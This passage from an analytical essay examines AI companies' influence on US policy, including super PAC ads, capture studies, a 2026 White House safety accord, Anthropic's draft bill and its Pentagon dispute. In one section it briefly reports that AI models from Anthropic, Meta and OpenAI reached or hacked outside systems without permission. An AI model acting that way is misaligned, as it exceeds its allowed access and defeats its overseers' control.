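The results are a poor test of public opinion on preemption. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters learned little about AI law from either ad. Democrats also did well across the country, and data centers had become unpopular, with voters rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same night.

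### Two studies of how influence works

Money is only one way to influence policy. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies affect regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and 13 named advocacy, such as lobbying. The experts also described influence through academic research, the media, control of information and the industry's high status. The interviews are useful for deciding where to look for influence, and agenda-setting describes the argument about a race with China fairly well. But the interviews record the experts' opinions about influence in general. The researchers did not examine whether a company changed a particular bill, which they would need to do to show regulatory capture by their own definition.

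Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worked from published reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From those meetings and earlier research, they developed a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They then applied the list to 100 news articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection compiled by researchers and 75 sampled from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

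How often a mechanism appeared depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the Reuters articles. The labels also required a lot of judgment, since the two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. More importantly, the readers labeled attempts whether or not they worked. A company that complains in public about unfair rules counts as "playing victim" even if the rules stay the same. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. A reader using their scheme would probably label parts of the December order as a government adopting the industry's framing. This would be a fair description of the wording but wouldn't explain how it got there.

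### How far this is state capture

The campaign concerns the making of rules. Even the executive order, which cannot change US state law by itself, is meant to stop states from writing or enforcing certain laws.

The payments fit the 2000 definition of state capture less well. Officials and their allies received campaign money, and Trump received donations for his inauguration and ballroom, but none of these sources describes an illicit payment in return for preemption. Under that definition, the payments count as influence. They could be "legal corruption" if they bought the policy, but nobody has established that they did.

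If preemption succeeded, developers would save on compliance, and small companies would share in the savings. People in US states with stronger laws would lose protections, at least until Congress replaced them. The benefits would therefore be concentrated, although less so than when one firm buys a decree that shuts out its rivals. Some members of the industry thought the loss of protections was too great and funded opposition to preemption.

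The hardest question is whether officials would have acted anyway. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order in his first week back in office and was already inclined to oppose regulation. But preemption is an odd cause for Republicans, who usually defend the powers of US states, and several resisted it for that reason. Sacks and the donors may have been decisive inside the White House, but his investments and their timing are only circumstantial evidence of this.

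The checks held up best in Congress, where the moratorium failed even with Republicans in control of both chambers. They were weaker against the executive order, because the president could threaten lawsuits and withhold grants without a vote. The order has weak legal force, but it can still be effective because a US state may prefer to change its law rather than spend years challenging the president in a case it could lose.

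The European Union has faced a similar argument about its AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, sought to delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months as part of a "simplification" of digital law. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted the industry's call for simplification uncritically. They also say that drafters weakened a code of practice for general-purpose AI models at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. As in Washington, the complaint is about red tape, and it is difficult to separate the companies' influence from the government's own worries about competitiveness. But the EU is revising its own law, whereas the American moratorium would have stopped US states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing them.

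## The 2026 AI safety agreement and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While Congress argued over US state laws, the Trump administration responded to a series of AI safety failures with a voluntary agreement that, by most accounts, the head of Meta had drafted. The signatories included Anthropic, which had lost a court case against the Pentagon four days earlier. The agreement suggests that AI companies are strong enough to write government policy, but in the Pentagon case the government seemed able to punish a company that refused its terms.

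### What the companies promised

On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and then published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (He now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives who signed it with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

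The accord is 308 words long. It commits each company to four layers of control over its frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
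3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Mascellino, the text leaves open the possibility of making these measures binding later.

The accord has almost no means of enforcement. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026), an unsigned article on an advocacy site, points out that it has no named auditor, deadline, duty to publish results or penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". Even the draft law that House Democrats rejected in June would have required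 audits twice a year.

The outside audit is the most demanding of the four layers, but each company chooses its own auditor and can pick a lenient one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, calls for rules on auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. YAC News alleges that three of the signatories are building the body that would certify these auditors. If so, the companies would help decide who can audit them.

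There were already reasons to doubt the internal layers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the lunch, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes both the disclosures and the *Times* report.

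### Who wrote the accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, then talked to Huang and sent a draft round before the lunch, and that Huang helped to gather support. *Politico* confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

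These sources are anonymous, but two newsrooms separately reached the same account. The evidence of authorship is therefore much stronger than for the order against US state AI laws, where critics could point only to shared arguments and convenient timing. It is normal for a company to draft its own promise, but unusual that the president also signed this one and presented it as the government's answer.

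Earlier in 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to accept oversight in limited circumstances. Under one clause, nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. In *Trump is replacing capitalism with cronyism*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the economist Joseph Stiglitz says this clearly reflects the influence of men like Zuckerberg and Musk. He infers that from the wording, but an administration hostile to regulation could just as easily have written it unprompted. The clause also limits only how officials may read one section of the order, and it cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law.

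### Too little regulation or too much

Critics have made two opposite charges of capture. One is that the companies replaced binding law with promises. The other is that large AI companies want regulation because they can afford to comply with it and their smaller rivals can't.

The accord's reception gives some support to the charge that promises replaced law. Vice President JD Vance told the executives that the answer was to take the risks seriously, "not to come to the government for a regulatory regime". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the matter as settled. But the promises could only have replaced a law if one was otherwise likely, and Trump had been resisting calls for new safety rules for some time, while Congress was not close to passing any.

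The opposite charge is older, and writers on the right have pressed it hardest. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent. The board decided which companies could fly the main American routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column published eight days before the lunch, argues that "capture" is the wrong word. He says big business has no need to capture the regulations because it is their father, and he calls the result "regulatory robbery". The correction is useful because regulatory capture suggests an agency that once served the public and later came to serve the industry, whereas Carney means companies that shape the rules from the start. Hellman and colleagues also studied how companies shape rules as they are made, but they would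 have called this influence unless it involved illicit payments.

R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers let companies do this because they lack expertise, so worried legislators turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. Vance started from much the same premise, that officials know less about AI than the people building it, and concluded that the companies should be left to manage the risks. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds the standard economic explanation that a badly designed rule can bring large benefits to a few companies while spreading its costs thinly over everyone else, which gives the companies much more reason to organize. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the ban on fraud, instead of new rules for each technology. That would leave incumbents with fewer rules to shape in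 their favor. But courts usually award damages after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a biological attack.

Most of this criticism targets Anthropic. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes and cars. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes such fears as conveniently crushing his competition. If governments treated AI like nuclear material, very few companies would be allowed to handle it, and Anthropic would expect to be one of them. The worry also appears on the left. In the *New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

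In October, about two weeks after signing the accord, Anthropic was offering lawmakers its own draft bill. According to *Politico*'s summary, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant calls the bill "remarkably self-serving".

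It may be, but these thresholds do not look designed to crush start-ups. They would rarely let the government block anyone's model, including Anthropic's. A bill meant to protect incumbents would more likely require expensive licences or reports from every developer, however small. A more natural complaint about Anthropic's thresholds is that they require too little.

### The companies' reply and how to test it

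The companies respond to the complaint about empty promises by saying that the accord was never meant to be the last step. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". On protecting incumbents, Anthropic responds that the danger is real. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Amodei said after the lunch that "the technology has very real risks". In August, when Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the offices that issue American driving licences), he had defended the company's position at length on X (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's leaked share prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is some evidence of sincerity, though companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of.

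Lobbying records and successive drafts of a bill would be more informative than the companies' motives, because a sincere company can still benefit from the rules it recommends. If the companies want to avoid legislation, they are likely to oppose attempts to make the accord's audits compulsory and to cite the accord as the reason. If they want to burden rivals, they are likely to support rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small developers, while start-ups oppose the same rules. It would also help to know how the companies respond to proposals that would burden them more than anyone else.

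The evidence so far suggests that AI companies want different things. On November 30 Amodei published an essay calling for significant federal regulation. OpenAI's president, who had signed the same accord as Amodei, is among the largest donors to a network that favors light rules. Anthropic's shares soared on the day of the essay (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*), but shares rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of what investors thought of it. Asking for regulation has also gone badly for Anthropic at least once. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, the company lobbied for export controls on Nvidia's chips, and the administration later put export controls on Anthropic's own frontier models and then on OpenAI's. If Anthropic had captured export policy, it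 would presumably have got the chip controls it asked for and avoided controls on its own models.

Both charges can be charges of regulatory capture, since *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) counts both safety and innovation among the goals that capture can damage. State capture is harder to show. The executives did shape the government's policy, but the policy was to make no binding rule. None of the reports links the accord to a payment, although Trump gained a document he could cite as proof that a divided industry could govern itself. The six companies kept their obligations voluntary. Smaller rivals lost nothing, and the public lost only if the government would otherwise have made a binding rule, which Trump would probably have resisted. Congress and US states can still legislate, and the accord gives no one a legal defense against their laws. Under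 the 2000 definitions, this is influence, and the evidence for it is the best in any of the American cases because it is fairly clear who wrote the accord.

### The dependence argument

A company could also gain power over a government without writing any policy. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argue that the American government has become caught in a loop:

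1. An agency hands a complex function to a company that has better technology.
2. The agency comes to depend on the company. Its records, communications and analysis run on private systems that officials cannot properly audit or copy.
3. Dependence gives the company leverage over policy and purchasing.
4. The company uses its leverage to win more of the government's work, and the dependence grows.

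They distinguish privatization, which moves a task into private hands, from state capture, which moves the power to decide. A city that hires a company to collect rubbish has privatized a service but still sets the collection schedule. The loop becomes capture only if the supplier starts to influence such decisions because the government cannot do without it.

American companies have held great power before. The United Fruit Company built railways and ports across Central America and intervened in several countries' politics, and oil companies were often the government's main source of information about oil. Späth and Molinero argue that the US government never needed these companies to run its own offices. But today's technology companies supply cloud computing, communications and data analysis to every part of government, and officials increasingly rely on them both to understand events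 and to act on them.

The paper defines state capture more broadly than the work it cites for the definition. Its definition includes agenda-setting and control of information, and doesn't require illicit payments. Its conclusion, that these dependencies "risk coalescing" into state capture unless governments intervene, is partly a forecast. The link between dependence and leverage most needs evidence, because an agency may rely heavily on a supplier and still get its way if the supplier needs the money or a competitor wants the contract.

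### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and named the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive military systems.

There were two designations, and the courts have ruled differently on them. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because the designations were made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November, that the majority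 accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is almost the reverse of state capture. Anthropic wanted conditions on the use of its own product, not a change in the law, and it gave officials nothing in return for them. It failed to get those conditions, and the government then penalized it. The courts did act as a check, but on the government's power rather than the company's. If the California court is right, the episode is closer to Kaufmann's capture *by* the state, in which rulers make institutions serve their own ends.

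The government's position has some merit, because decisions about weapons and surveillance belong to elected officials, and a supplier that can veto them has taken over part of a public decision. Späth and Molinero's definition of state capture arguably covers such a veto, even if it protects the public. But a company that declines to sell for a certain use leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and Congress can settle the question by law in either direction. A company refusing to sell is also very different from the government punishing it for refusing.

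The dispute counts against the simplest version of the dependence argument, in which a government that relies on a company ends up doing what the company wants. Anthropic made one of the most capable models in the world but could not get the Pentagon to accept two restrictions. The accord did not help Anthropic either, since Amodei signed it while his company was still under the designation.

However, the argument is about a handful of companies together, and the Pentagon did not have to do without all of them. The other signatories' companies also hold federal contracts. A government that can replace Anthropic with OpenAI or Google has leverage over each company, but it still depends on the group. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, find a way to compel the companies, or build its own model. Competition between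 suppliers may have protected the government here, and that protection would weaken if the industry shrank to one or two companies.

The appeals court's reasoning gives Späth and Molinero some support. The court accepted the government's argument that it is dangerous to rely on a system whose maker can change how it behaves, which is close to their own diagnosis. But they expected dependence to lead to more outsourcing, whereas the government's fear of dependence led it to cut off Anthropic as a supplier.

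Judging how much the government depended on Claude would require knowing how long it took to remove, what the replacement cost, and whether the next supplier got better terms. R Street Institute reports that businesses building on large AI models complain of high switching costs, so replacing Claude may have been harder than the government's confidence suggests. If it was quick and cheap, AI models are a poor example of dependence, even if governments do depend on other technology.

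The penalty could also affect companies outside the dispute, because a supplier that has watched Anthropic lose may stop asking for limits. Stiglitz's essay in Pearls and Irritations compares the administration's treatment of Anthropic to China's treatment of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, after he criticized regulators. The comparison is overstated as long as American courts can still rule against the government, as one did in August. But if suppliers do stop asking for limits, there would be less corporate influence for the same reason as in Belarus and Uzbekistan, which had low capture scores in 1999 because the state dominated firms too thoroughly for them to capture it.
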